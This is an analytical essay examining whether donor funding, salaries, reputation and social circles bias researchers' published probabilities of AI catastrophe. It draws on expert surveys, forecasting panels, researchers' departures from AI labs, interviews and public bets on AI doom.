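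An hour-long event with Soares changed some people's estimates. It consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and audience questions. The mean estimate rose to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

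If one hour can shift newcomers' views, years of lunches with worried colleagues could shift them much more, so a comparison has to match funded and unfunded people who spend time in similar company. Otherwise, a funded researcher might give a higher estimate than an unfunded one because of the people she met through her job, even if she would have been just as worried working there unpaid. But the Harvard study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. It also had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give answers they think he would like.

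### What the expert panel can and cannot show

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has the right sort of members for comparing forecasts by employer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts in four groups: computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Open Philanthropy helped fund the panel. In the first three rounds, which were mostly about how fast AI would improve and spread, the differences between the groups were small and rarely significant. The institute compared every pair of groups on each suitable question and found 32 significant differences out of 408, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

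This is slight evidence against the idea that people in industry talk up AI's progress because they profit from it. It is weaker evidence about whether safety funding affects estimates, because the four groups mix people with opposite incentives. Only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked for one of five leading companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. The policy group includes staff from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which is concerned with catastrophic risk, and from AI Now, which concentrates on the harms AI companies cause today. If donors raise some members' estimates and other employers lower others', the group's median may not change.

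The panel turned to catastrophe in its ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The forecasters answered separately for a world where AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

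| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute reports these figures for the experts as a whole, with no breakdown by employer or sector. It could easily publish one, since the panel's earlier results show that the institute knows which group each person belongs to. It would be even more useful to separate people whose organisations take money from safety donors, people with shares in AI companies, and people with neither.

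The table shows how much a comparison could go wrong by ignoring expectations about speed. Suppose two people agree with the medians for 2100, but one is certain that progress will be slow and the other is certain that it will be rapid. One will say 2% and the other 10%, a difference of 1.69 in log-odds. An incentive that pushed estimates from 5% to 20% would add only 1.56. So a study that matched people on everything except how fast they expect AI to improve could find a gap as large as the one critics attribute to grants, even if pay had no effect on anyone's estimate.

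Asking everyone about the same scenario avoids this problem without statistical adjustment. If safety researchers still gave much higher estimates than other people for the rapid scenario, differences in the speed they expect couldn't explain the gap. But like matching on speed, fixing the scenario would hide any effect that grants have on how soon people expect powerful AI.

The panel also asked about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Superforecasters generally have no safety job to protect, so people don't seem to need one to give a high estimate for this kind of harm. This inference doesn't extend to extinction, because estimates of it vary far more between groups.

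### Differences between people who are all paid to worry

The people in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey all worked on AI risk, so nearly all of them presumably had some incentive to say it was high, yet their estimates varied widely. According to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, the mean answer to Bensinger's question about the risk from too little technical safety research was 70% at MIRI (median 80%) and about 18.7% among people who named another employer (median 10%).

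The means differ by 2.3 in log-odds, so the gap between these groups of funded people is larger than the effect grants would need to have for the critics to be right. Only five respondents came from MIRI, but the gap is too wide to be due only to chance in who replied. MIRI's donors may reward pessimism more than other donors do, but it is at least as likely that MIRI hires people who find its arguments convincing. Either way, knowing only that a safety donor pays someone is not enough to predict their estimate very well.

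The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find out whether people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a project with 22 people. The concerned group were all experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They exchanged arguments, and each side learned to summarise the other's case well, but neither moved much. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

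These sceptics knew more by the end and were still not worried, which counts against reading Field's survey as evidence that sceptics would worry if they knew more. It doesn't show that pay caused the remaining gap. To explain the whole gap, pay would have to multiply the concerned group's odds by about 200, which is hard to believe. The project also deliberately recruited people who already disagreed.

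Most of the disagreement disappeared when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including major declines in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. If money made the concerned group exaggerate every danger from AI by the same large factor, their answer to this question should also have been far above the sceptics'. A critic can reasonably reply that donors pay for urgent problems, so only the estimate for this century needs to be high, but that is a more specific theory than the one the critics started with.

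### People paid to be unworried

If a salary can raise someone's estimate of AI risk, it can also lower it. In 2023 Yann LeCun put the risk below 1%, according to Field. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a lot to lose if the public or the government decided that AI was about to kill everyone. Anyone who discounts Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% because he runs a nonprofit that warns about AI should also discount LeCun's figure because he worked for Meta.

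LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so the three are probably better matched on knowledge of neural networks than any group in the surveys. Hinton, who has left Google, says 10% to 50%. Bengio, a university professor, is also very worried. LeCun, who worked for an AI company, gave the lowest figure, as the incentive theory predicts. But this is a comparison of only three people, and LeCun may have been happier to stay at an AI company because he wasn't worried. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% fits the theory less well, because he is a professor of computer science and his university would presumably still employ him if he gave a much lower figure.

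The founders of Mechanize have an even more direct interest, because their company's stated long-term aim is to automate all valuable work in the economy. When they published an essay arguing that the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book were unfalsifiable, one reader complained that people with that business model had too strong a motive to be read in good faith. Another reader pointed out that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was low.

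Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, defended himself by pointing to hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023 in which he had doubted the arguments for AI risk. He says he had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before Mechanize began. Scott Alexander defends Dario Amodei in the same way, and the defence has the same weakness in both cases, since owning the company may still have made Barnett more confident. Barnett thinks money matters much less than the social group people belong to, which would mean that critics of both sides are looking at the wrong incentive.

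Yudkowsky can make the same defence, since he was worried long before anyone paid him well. He says that in 2001, when his institute's main donor was funding it to build advanced AI as fast as possible, he told the donor that making such AI safe might be a problem. A researcher who only wanted to please his donor would have kept quiet. Much later, a supporter gave him a personal gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He has remained extremely pessimistic, which is mild evidence that he wasn't sounding pessimistic for the money. But the gift didn't protect his reputation, which would suffer much more than his finances if he announced that he had been wrong.

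It isn't clear which side has the stronger financial incentive. Barnett could become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds, and Yudkowsky's salary is small in comparison. But most start-ups fail, and the first extra million matters more to most people than the hundredth. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of what a person can spend. On that assumption, a 1% chance of being able to spend a hundred times as much adds 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, to expected wellbeing, while a guaranteed doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.69. A reliable salary could therefore influence someone more than a small chance of a fortune.

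Founders' incentives can also run in either direction, which complicates using them as a test. Andrew Ng thinks fear attracts investors, so a founder gains by sounding worried, while critics of Mechanize say a founder gains by sounding calm. Both can be true of different companies, but a critic has to say which incentive applies to which founder before looking at the estimates, because otherwise every founder's opinion will fit the theory that estimates follow incentives.

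### The argument about Tetlock's forecasters

People have argued about this in public since at least July 2023, when the results of a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues came out. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3.9%. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post that reported these figures, concluded that everyone should revise their views because superforecasters had previously done better than experts.

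One commenter attributed the gap to a "giant financial and status incentive for AI safety workers to inflate the dangers". Another was baffled and replied that, for somebody who wanted to be rich and famous, the job "wouldn't even make the Top 1000 list". The first commenter answered that these researchers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high.

They were addressing different questions, one about why people enter the field and the other about what happens once they are in it. Someone can take a large pay cut to work on AI safety out of pure altruism, and ten years later have a mortgage and a specialised CV that give them a strong interest in the danger being real.

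Pay records could test the claim about career choice, though the answer probably depends on the person. In the argument over Mechanize, one participant noted that METR offers up to $450,000 for a senior researcher, while a safety job at OpenAI starts at $310,000 to $460,000 plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. An engineer who could get the OpenAI job gives up a lot of money by working for a nonprofit, but a philosopher whose alternative is a temporary university post may get a large raise. If money attracts people to the field, the effect should be easier to see among people in the philosopher's position.

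If concern about job security inflates estimates, then among people who were equally worried when they joined AI safety, those with the fewest other career options should now give the highest numbers. An engineer can leave for an ordinary software job within weeks, but someone who has spent a whole career warning about extinction can't easily use that experience elsewhere. This test doesn't require unfunded people, since everyone in it can have the same donor. But researchers would have to record initial concern and career options properly, because people who think the world is ending may not bother to keep other options open.

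Other commenters raised selection effects, and the critic added that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts. The reply in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* was that selection works in both directions, because forecasters who think the risk is over 1% may already have left to work on AI safety, which would make the remaining forecasters seem less worried. Old forecasts by people who later changed careers could show how often this happens.

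In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference could account for some of the gap between their estimates without money or expertise mattering. If everyone who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than everyone who hadn't, the median expert would be a non-attender more worried than about 86% of the non-attending experts. The median superforecaster would also be a non-attender, but more worried than only about 55% of the non-attending superforecasters. The obvious check is to compare experts with superforecasters among those who attended, and then among those who didn't. Attendance is only a rough measure of whether someone was already worried, but the organisers collected the data, so the check would take almost no extra work.

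One commenter rejected the incentive explanation because it is "so easy to vary" and would fit AI developers who play down the danger just as well. A study could address this objection by ranking people in advance by how much they would gain or lose if everyone came to believe the risk was high, with safety advocates at one end, company founders at the other and tenured professors in the middle. If estimates followed that ranking among people who had been equally worried ten years earlier, the pattern would be hard to explain except by incentives or by the people they had spent time with since.

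## Do estimates fall after people leave the field?

A researcher who leaves a job keeps her knowledge and most of her opinions but loses the salary, so departures are a natural way to test whether pay affects risk estimates. But most of the well-known departures were from AI companies, and several of the people who left then joined nonprofits that warn about AI, which gave them more reason to sound worried.

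### Three kinds of exit

| Exit | Incentive that ends | Incentive that may begin | What should happen if donors' money inflates estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an AI company to a safety nonprofit | Salary and shares that depend on the company | Dependence on donors who worry about AI | The estimate rises |
| From paid safety work to an unrelated job | Dependence on those donors | None | The estimate falls |
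| From a job to retirement or independence | Whatever the old employer rewarded | Book sales, speaking fees, public attention | The estimate falls, if donors paid for the old job |

People who gave up donor-funded safety work, either for another occupation or to live on their own money, can help test whether donor funding inflates AI risk estimates. A move from a company to a nonprofit can't test this, because critics and safety researchers both expect the person's estimate to rise. Critics think the nonprofit rewards alarm, while safety researchers think the person can finally speak freely or left because they were growing more worried.

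If employees of AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise the value of their shares, as critics allege, they should sound less alarmed once they no longer own any. The people who have left the laboratories mostly don't sound less alarmed.

### What the best-known leavers said before and after

| Person | Exit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google to retirement, 2023 | "Not inconceivable" | 10% to 50% |
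| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI to a nonprofit, 2024 | Roughly 65% by 2070 | 70% in 2024, about 80% more recently |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI to a nonprofit, 2021 | No comparable figure | "50/50", assuming human-level AI |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic to independence, 2026 | Worried, no figure | "Definitely a doomer", no figure |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind, 2026 | Disputed many arguments for the risk, no figure | Agrees with Coxon, no figure |

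Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023, and he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Two months earlier, when an interviewer asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he had called it "not inconceivable". His later percentages sound more alarming, but we can't measure the change because that earlier answer wasn't a number. His case also doesn't test whether estimates fall when people lose a reason to sound worried. Google had paid him, not a safety donor, so leaving removed a reason to keep quiet.

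Kokotajlo is the only one of the five with estimates from both before and after he left. In 2021, while working for a donor-funded nonprofit before joining OpenAI, he reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk and gave roughly 65% for a catastrophe by 2070. He left OpenAI in April 2024 and told the New York Times that June that his figure was 70%. The rise from 65% to 80% is about 0.8 in log-odds, which is close to how far the median machine-learning author moved between 2023 and 2024. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but a change of employer doesn't seem necessary to explain the change in his estimate.

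He also took a large financial risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, this endangered about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later withdrew the threat to take back former employees' shares, so he risked much more than he lost. He next worked at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit he founded.

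Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. In 2023 he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He does not seem to have published an earlier estimate of either. Donors funded the centre. Good Ventures Foundation, which belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists $1.25 million for its alignment research in the foundation's tax return, *Return of Private Foundation*, for the year to June 2023. In 2024 he moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute, where he no longer depended on donors but still had a professional interest in the subject. His warnings in 2026 were, if anything, more urgent.

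Turner's cells are blank, but he commented on extinction risk both before and after leaving DeepMind. In March 2024, while he worked there, he published an essay arguing that many of the standard arguments for extinction risk were wrong. He left in June 2026. In September, after Coxon resigned, Turner agreed with him and said that many people in the field think their own work might kill everyone, according to Common Dreams. That is a claim about what other people believe. Turner may well have become more worried, but his estimate could also be unchanged, because someone can reject a bad argument for a conclusion and accept the conclusion for other reasons.

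Some departures that journalists group with these had other motives. Jonathan Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies, a considerable sacrifice, but the reason he gave was the concentration of power in the laboratories. It would be a mistake to count his departure as evidence of extinction risk.

### What Coxon gave up

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and that employees' shares vest after six. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years and had presumably collected their stock. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

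Giving up his shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. The cost barely figured in his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), which is what a sincere person would be likely to say. Someone who expects to die before 2030 has little use for shares that will make him rich in 2035, so he sacrifices less than anyone else would by giving them up and is more likely to do it. But the sacrifice doesn't show how Coxon came to his belief, and the size of the forfeited stake isn't public.

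His opinions before he resigned are better documented than most people's. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes how he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school as a teenager and feared rogue AI long before he worked in the industry. He joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and images. A former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns. A friend tried to persuade him that pretraining was dangerous and that he should stop, but he continued.

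His opinion of governments seems to have changed. He used to assume that they would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who stops expecting governments to coordinate should raise his risk estimate even if he learns nothing new about neural networks.

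He switched to safety research a week before he resigned, so for most of his career he was paid to make models more capable. His employers had no obvious reason to reward him for saying that the models might kill everyone.

### The scholarship

Critics also cite Coxon's $20,000 scholarship, which Townhall presents as one of the "incentives behind the panic". The AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel gives the amount as $20,159 and credits the figure to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates donors. The group says the figure comes from Good Ventures' filings. Goertzel (2026) adds in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

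Good Ventures Foundation publicly names individual recipients and their award amounts in at least one tax return, which covers July 2022 to June 2023. It lists two awards under the Long-Term Future Scholarship Program, for $33,750 and $38,000. The programme therefore existed, and an award of $20,159 would be unremarkable. The claim that Coxon himself received an award still depends on the Capital Research Center's reading. Because the foundation's tax year begins in July, an award from 2022 could be in this return or the previous one, so anyone repeating the claim should say which return lists it.

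If the claim is accurate, Coxon received the money before he had worked for an AI company, and he then spent three years building models. It was a single payment, so by 2026 he had no further payments to lose by disagreeing with the donor. A critic would do better to treat the scholarship as evidence of selection, since a programme for people who care about the long-term future will attract readers of *Superintelligence*.

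Goertzel's own account makes it harder to attribute Coxon's worry to money. He calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry to change it from within. If that is right, Coxon was worried before he had the salary and probably before the scholarship, so neither can have created the worry. The claim that he joined with this plan also fits badly with the friend's failure to persuade him to leave pretraining.

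Criticism of Coxon's future income is fairer. Goertzel notes that Coxon told TIME he hopes to do work similar to the AI Futures Project's. If he does, he may depend on donors who worry about AI, which would give him a reason to keep his estimates high. Estimates he had written down in 2022 and in the spring of 2026 would have been more useful.

### People who moved the other way

To support their theory, critics would have to find people who became less worried after they stopped taking safety money. A few well-known sceptics have worked in or near the field, but almost all of them became sceptical before they left.

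In January 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere published an essay on why he was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. One of his reasons was that people who worry about AI put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for the danger than arguments against it. He was working at a small donor-funded research institute at the time, and he later helped start Sentinel, a group that watches for early signs of global catastrophes. He therefore criticized high estimates without leaving the field, and his income still depended on people who take catastrophes seriously.

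In November 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's *AI Is Easy to Control* put the risk at about 1%, calling it "a tail risk worth considering". Pope was a doctoral student. Belrose had worked at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, and by then led research on the inner workings of models at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds AI in the open. Of these cases, hers comes closest to what critics need, but there is no estimate from her time at FAR AI to show whether her figure fell. She had also moved to an organisation whose open approach would suffer if governments judged publishing models too dangerous.

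The founders of Mechanize came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Good Ventures, a donor worried about AI, paid $1.96 million for Epoch's work in the year to June 2023. Matthew Barnett and his co-founders left in 2025 and took money from investors instead, which reversed their incentive. A fall in their risk estimates after that would have been impossible to interpret. But Barnett had been publishing his doubts about AI risk since at least 2023, while Good Ventures was funding his employer.

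These people show that a safety donor's money doesn't prevent someone from arguing for a low estimate, which counts against the crudest form of the accusation. They are weak evidence about the average estimate, because a funder can tolerate a few sceptics while everyone else leans slightly towards alarm, and because Epoch's job was to collect data, which didn't require it to sound alarmed.

The clearest example of someone leaving for unrelated work is an Anthropic safety researcher who left earlier in 2026 to take up poetry. According to Reporter.gr, he warned as he left that "the world is in danger", though he presumably had no financial reason to exaggerate AI risk in his new work. But he wrote this in a farewell message, before losing his salary had time to affect his views, and the message included no probability. He had also worked for a company rather than on grants. An estimate from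 a grant-funded researcher three years after moving to an unrelated job would be far more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

### The Palisade interviews

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says the staff described their concern as sincere and not marketing. They also said that the laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If so, the desire for status inside the companies lowers estimates, or at least discourages people from mentioning them.

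Palisade admits in its FAQ that the sample isn't representative. The Czech technology site Smartmania summarises the reasons: Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, is Palisade's founder, according to Longterm Wiki.

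Neel Nanda, who works at DeepMind, gives at least a 10% chance of human extinction and considers that figure "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has left both OpenAI and DeepMind and now works for the nonprofit Resolution, compares the chance to a coin toss. Other staff who have stayed give figures across the same range, so this contrast doesn't show that people become more pessimistic, or more honest, once they leave. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gives a figure of 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal.

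Irving might have said 50% when he still worked at DeepMind, and Nanda might say 10% after leaving. We would need estimates from the same person before and after leaving to know whether they changed. Nanda says he would resign if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Employees who reason this way may stay because they think the problem can be solved, while colleagues who disagree leave. The leavers would then have a higher average estimate even if nobody changed their mind.

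Mary Phuong of DeepMind volunteers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. She is right, but viewers also need to know which way that might bias her estimate. A viewer who thinks fear helps sell AI should adjust it down, while one who thinks DeepMind would rather its staff didn't discuss extinction should adjust it up. Her candour doesn't settle which viewer is right, and it may make her more persuasive either way.

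Palisade could make the series more useful by publishing all 22 interviews and saying how many people refused. It could also interview the same people again in 2028, by which time several will probably have changed jobs.

### Why a list of cases cannot give a rate

We can't tell from stories like these how often estimates fall after people leave, however many we collect, because which stories become public depends on what the leaver thinks.

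Suppose 200 people leave paid safety work. Over the next two years, 100 become less worried, 80 don't change and 20 become more worried. Most say nothing in public, since people who have stopped worrying about AI usually write about other things. If one in twenty of those who are less worried or unchanged says so, and half of those who are more worried do, the public record will show five people whose estimates fell, four whose estimates didn't change and ten whose estimates rose. A journalist relying on this record would conclude that more than half of leavers become more worried, when the true figure is 10%.

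If someone from a well-known safety organisation became sceptical of AI risk, investors and politicians who want less regulation would publicise it widely. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at nonprofits quickly spread Coxon's statements, and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, could do the same for a defector from the safety side. They have few famous defectors to promote, which is slight evidence that dramatic reversals are rare, though it doesn't rule out hundreds of small, quiet ones.

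People also leave because they have begun to doubt the risk. Suppose a researcher joins a safety nonprofit with a risk estimate of 20%, lowers it to 10% after reading some good objections, and resigns six months later because the work no longer seems urgent. Anyone who compares her first estimate with one she gives after leaving will attribute the drop to the lost salary, although all of it happened while she was still being paid. The comparison needs an estimate from shortly before she resigned, preferably from before she had decided to.

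Alarmed people who leave AI companies present the same problem. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026 and later wrote that "we may not survive this", but he presumably already thought so while he was at Anthropic.

### When the salary ends but the reputation does not

Kokotajlo could manage without the AI Futures Project, but he would still be known for writing *AI 2027* wherever he worked. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills interviewed him. If either of them announced next year that the risk was 2%, he would have to tell friends, colleagues and a very large audience that he had frightened them for nothing. Leaving a job doesn't remove this incentive to keep an estimate high, and resigning publicly over the danger probably strengthens it.

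This weakens the test for critics and safety researchers alike. The researcher whose evidence supports 5% but who says 20% is inflating her estimate by 1.56 in log-odds. If 0.5 of that comes from her salary and the rest from her reputation and her friends, her estimate will fall only to about 13% when she leaves. Someone studying her estimates would see a modest fall and might conclude that incentives hardly matter, even though they account for 15 of the original 20 percentage points.

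A critic could say that anyone whose estimate stays the same after leaving safety work is protecting their reputation. If so, among people who leave, estimates should fall further for those who never gave one publicly than for those who are famous for theirs, and the famous people's estimates should fall further in anonymous answers than in interviews.

Someone known for careful forecasting may gain by announcing that she was wrong, so reputation doesn't always discourage people from changing their estimates. A study therefore needs to record what a person is known for, as well as how many people know her.

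### A before-and-after panel

A better test would start before anyone leaves the field. Researchers would recruit a panel of people working in donor-funded safety research, at AI companies and in ordinary academic jobs. Every six months, they would ask each person for the same AI risk estimate, with the same deadline and wording, and they would continue after people changed jobs. An organisation that neither employs nor funds the participants would hold the answers, so that no donor could see who had become less worried.

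In each round, participants would also report who pays them, whether they are thinking of leaving the field, why, and whether they hope to come back. The last question matters because a researcher who is between grants and hopes to return still has the incentive. The study would need to pay people who leave as much for answering as those who stay, or it would soon lose the people it was set up to follow.

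The analysis would match each person who left the field with people who had given similar estimates, in similar jobs, but stayed. Suppose the leavers' average falls from 20% to 14% over three years while the stayers' rises from 20% to 22%. The leavers have moved by −0.43 in log-odds and the stayers by +0.12, so the effect of leaving is −0.55, if nothing else separated the two groups. That would be a real effect and embarrassing for the field, but only about a third of the 1.56 that the critics need.

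Whatever made people leave the field usually also separates them from the colleagues who stayed. The best cases are therefore people who had no choice, because a visa ran out, a parent fell ill, or a funder went bankrupt for reasons unconnected with AI. They didn't resign because they had stopped worrying or because they wanted to warn the world, so if their estimates fell while their former colleagues' stayed the same, doubts they had before leaving couldn't explain the fall.

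The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could produce the first comparisons without recruiting anyone new if it repeats its 2026 questions about AI catastrophes and records changes of employer. But few of its members live on safety grants, and it would have to wait for some of them to leave the field.

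## Do people bet, save and answer anonymously as they speak in public?

A researcher who publicly puts the risk from AI at 20% but believes it is 5% might reveal the lower figure when he can be honest without consequences or would lose money by lying. He might write 5% on an anonymous form, refuse a bet that makes sense only at 20%, and keep paying into his pension as usual. These tests can detect strategic reporting but not motivated reasoning, because someone who sincerely believes 20% because it is convenient will also write 20% on the form and bet on it.

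### Named and anonymous answers

If safety researchers exaggerate AI risk to please donors, they should give lower estimates anonymously than in public. Staff at AI companies should give higher estimates anonymously if their employers discourage talk of extinction. If both groups follow the evidence, their anonymous and public estimates should match. A study that pooled the two groups could miss both effects because they would partly cancel.

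The cleanest test would ask everyone in a group the same question and choose at random whose names to publish. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk allows a rough substitute, because 27 of the 44 respondents named their employer and 17 didn't. The published averages imply that the 17 gave a mean answer of roughly 44% to his second question, compared with about 38% for the 27. Those who didn't name their employer were, if anything, slightly more worried, the opposite of what critics would expect. But naming an employer reveals much less about a person than signing an answer, and the difference could be explained by a few extra people among the 17 from MIRI, which is very pessimistic.

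The organisers of the February 2026 summit could do a similar check. Their median of 25% comes from the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, so they could report whether anyone who refused gave higher or lower numbers.

Journalists quote people with striking numbers, so public figures would be higher even if each person gave the same estimate in every setting. The gap between Daniel Kokotajlo's public 80% and that 25% therefore doesn't show that people exaggerate in public.

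### How to bet on the end of the world

Someone who expects human extinction can't benefit from an ordinary bet on it, because she would be dead by the time she won. Instead, the sceptic can pay her now, and she repays the money with interest if the world is still here on an agreed date.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* says that Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and that Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". The bet therefore covers fewer outcomes than most AI risk estimates do, since Yudkowsky would still owe the money if AI took permanent control of the world but some humans survived.

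Let *p* be the probability that the world ends in time, and *r* the yearly rate at which Yudkowsky would discount future money if there were no such danger. He breaks even when the $100 equals what he expects to repay, discounted over 13 years:

*100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13*

| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Probability at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
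| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

So the same bet could imply a probability of 50% or almost zero, depending on how much he wants the money now. Caplan himself described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his $100 by 2030 without betting.

The option to save or borrow makes the problem worse. Suppose Yudkowsky had $100 in savings earning 2% after inflation and wanted to spend $100 before any catastrophe. If he spent his savings and the world survived, he would be about $129 poorer in 2030. If he took Caplan's money instead, he would owe $200. Spending the savings is better however likely he thinks doom is, and so is borrowing at less than 5.5% after inflation. Someone who can only borrow at 10% should prefer Caplan's money to the loan even if she thinks AI is harmless. For anyone who can save or borrow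 freely, the decision depends on the interest rate, not on *p*.

Doubt about being paid also distorts the result. At a discount rate of 2%, Caplan should accept the bet if he puts the risk below 35%. If he thinks there is only an 80% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs will pay, that threshold falls to 19%. If he refused because of that doubt, he would look more worried about AI than he is.

A public record of such bets can also hurt pessimists' reputations but never help them. People will be around to see the result only if the world survives, in which case Yudkowsky will have lost.

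### Who took the bets

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan says that none of Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples" had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn did in 2026. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030.

Most pessimists could probably have spent savings or borrowed on better terms, so nine years without takers is less damaging to them than it looks. Colbourn's deal was worse than Yudkowsky's, because doubling the money in under four years amounts to an interest rate of about 19% or more after inflation. Colbourn had said earlier that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%, which was still cheaper than Caplan's offer, so he probably had other reasons to accept.

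One of them may have been publicity. Colbourn had already made a similar bet with a donor to animal charities, who sent €10,000 in advance to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Colbourn said at the time that a bet against someone outside effective altruism would have more signalling value. He seems sincere, having put the chance of doom at about 90% if human-level AI arrives, which he expected within five years. But a campaigner could make the same kind of bet without believing the prediction, and treat the loss as an advertising cost. A public bet is partly a public statement, so the incentives that critics worry about still apply to it.

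Under the announcement of the €10,000 bet, another person worried about AI offered to bet against Colbourn because they thought AI probably wouldn't kill everyone by the end of 2027. This is mild evidence against the idea that people in this movement simply back the most alarming estimate.

### Bets on dates and growth

Bets about when AI will transform the economy avoid some of these problems, because both sides expect to be alive when the bet is settled. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, real US GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Recoveries from recessions don't count, and the population figure leaves out AI systems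 even if official statistics come to include them.

The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. But if that growth happens, everyone may be so rich that an extra dollar matters less. If a dollar would then be worth half as much to MacAskill's side, they should accept the bet only if they think the chance is at least 33%. No money is held in escrow, so the bet depends on the bettors' reputations for paying.

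MacAskill put up $10,000 of the money, and if he wins, Moll pays $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. MacAskill can therefore lose money on the bet but can't make any. This is decent evidence that he takes explosive growth seriously, though $10,000 is a small amount to risk for a public figure whose reputation depends partly on being right about AI. The bet doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is.

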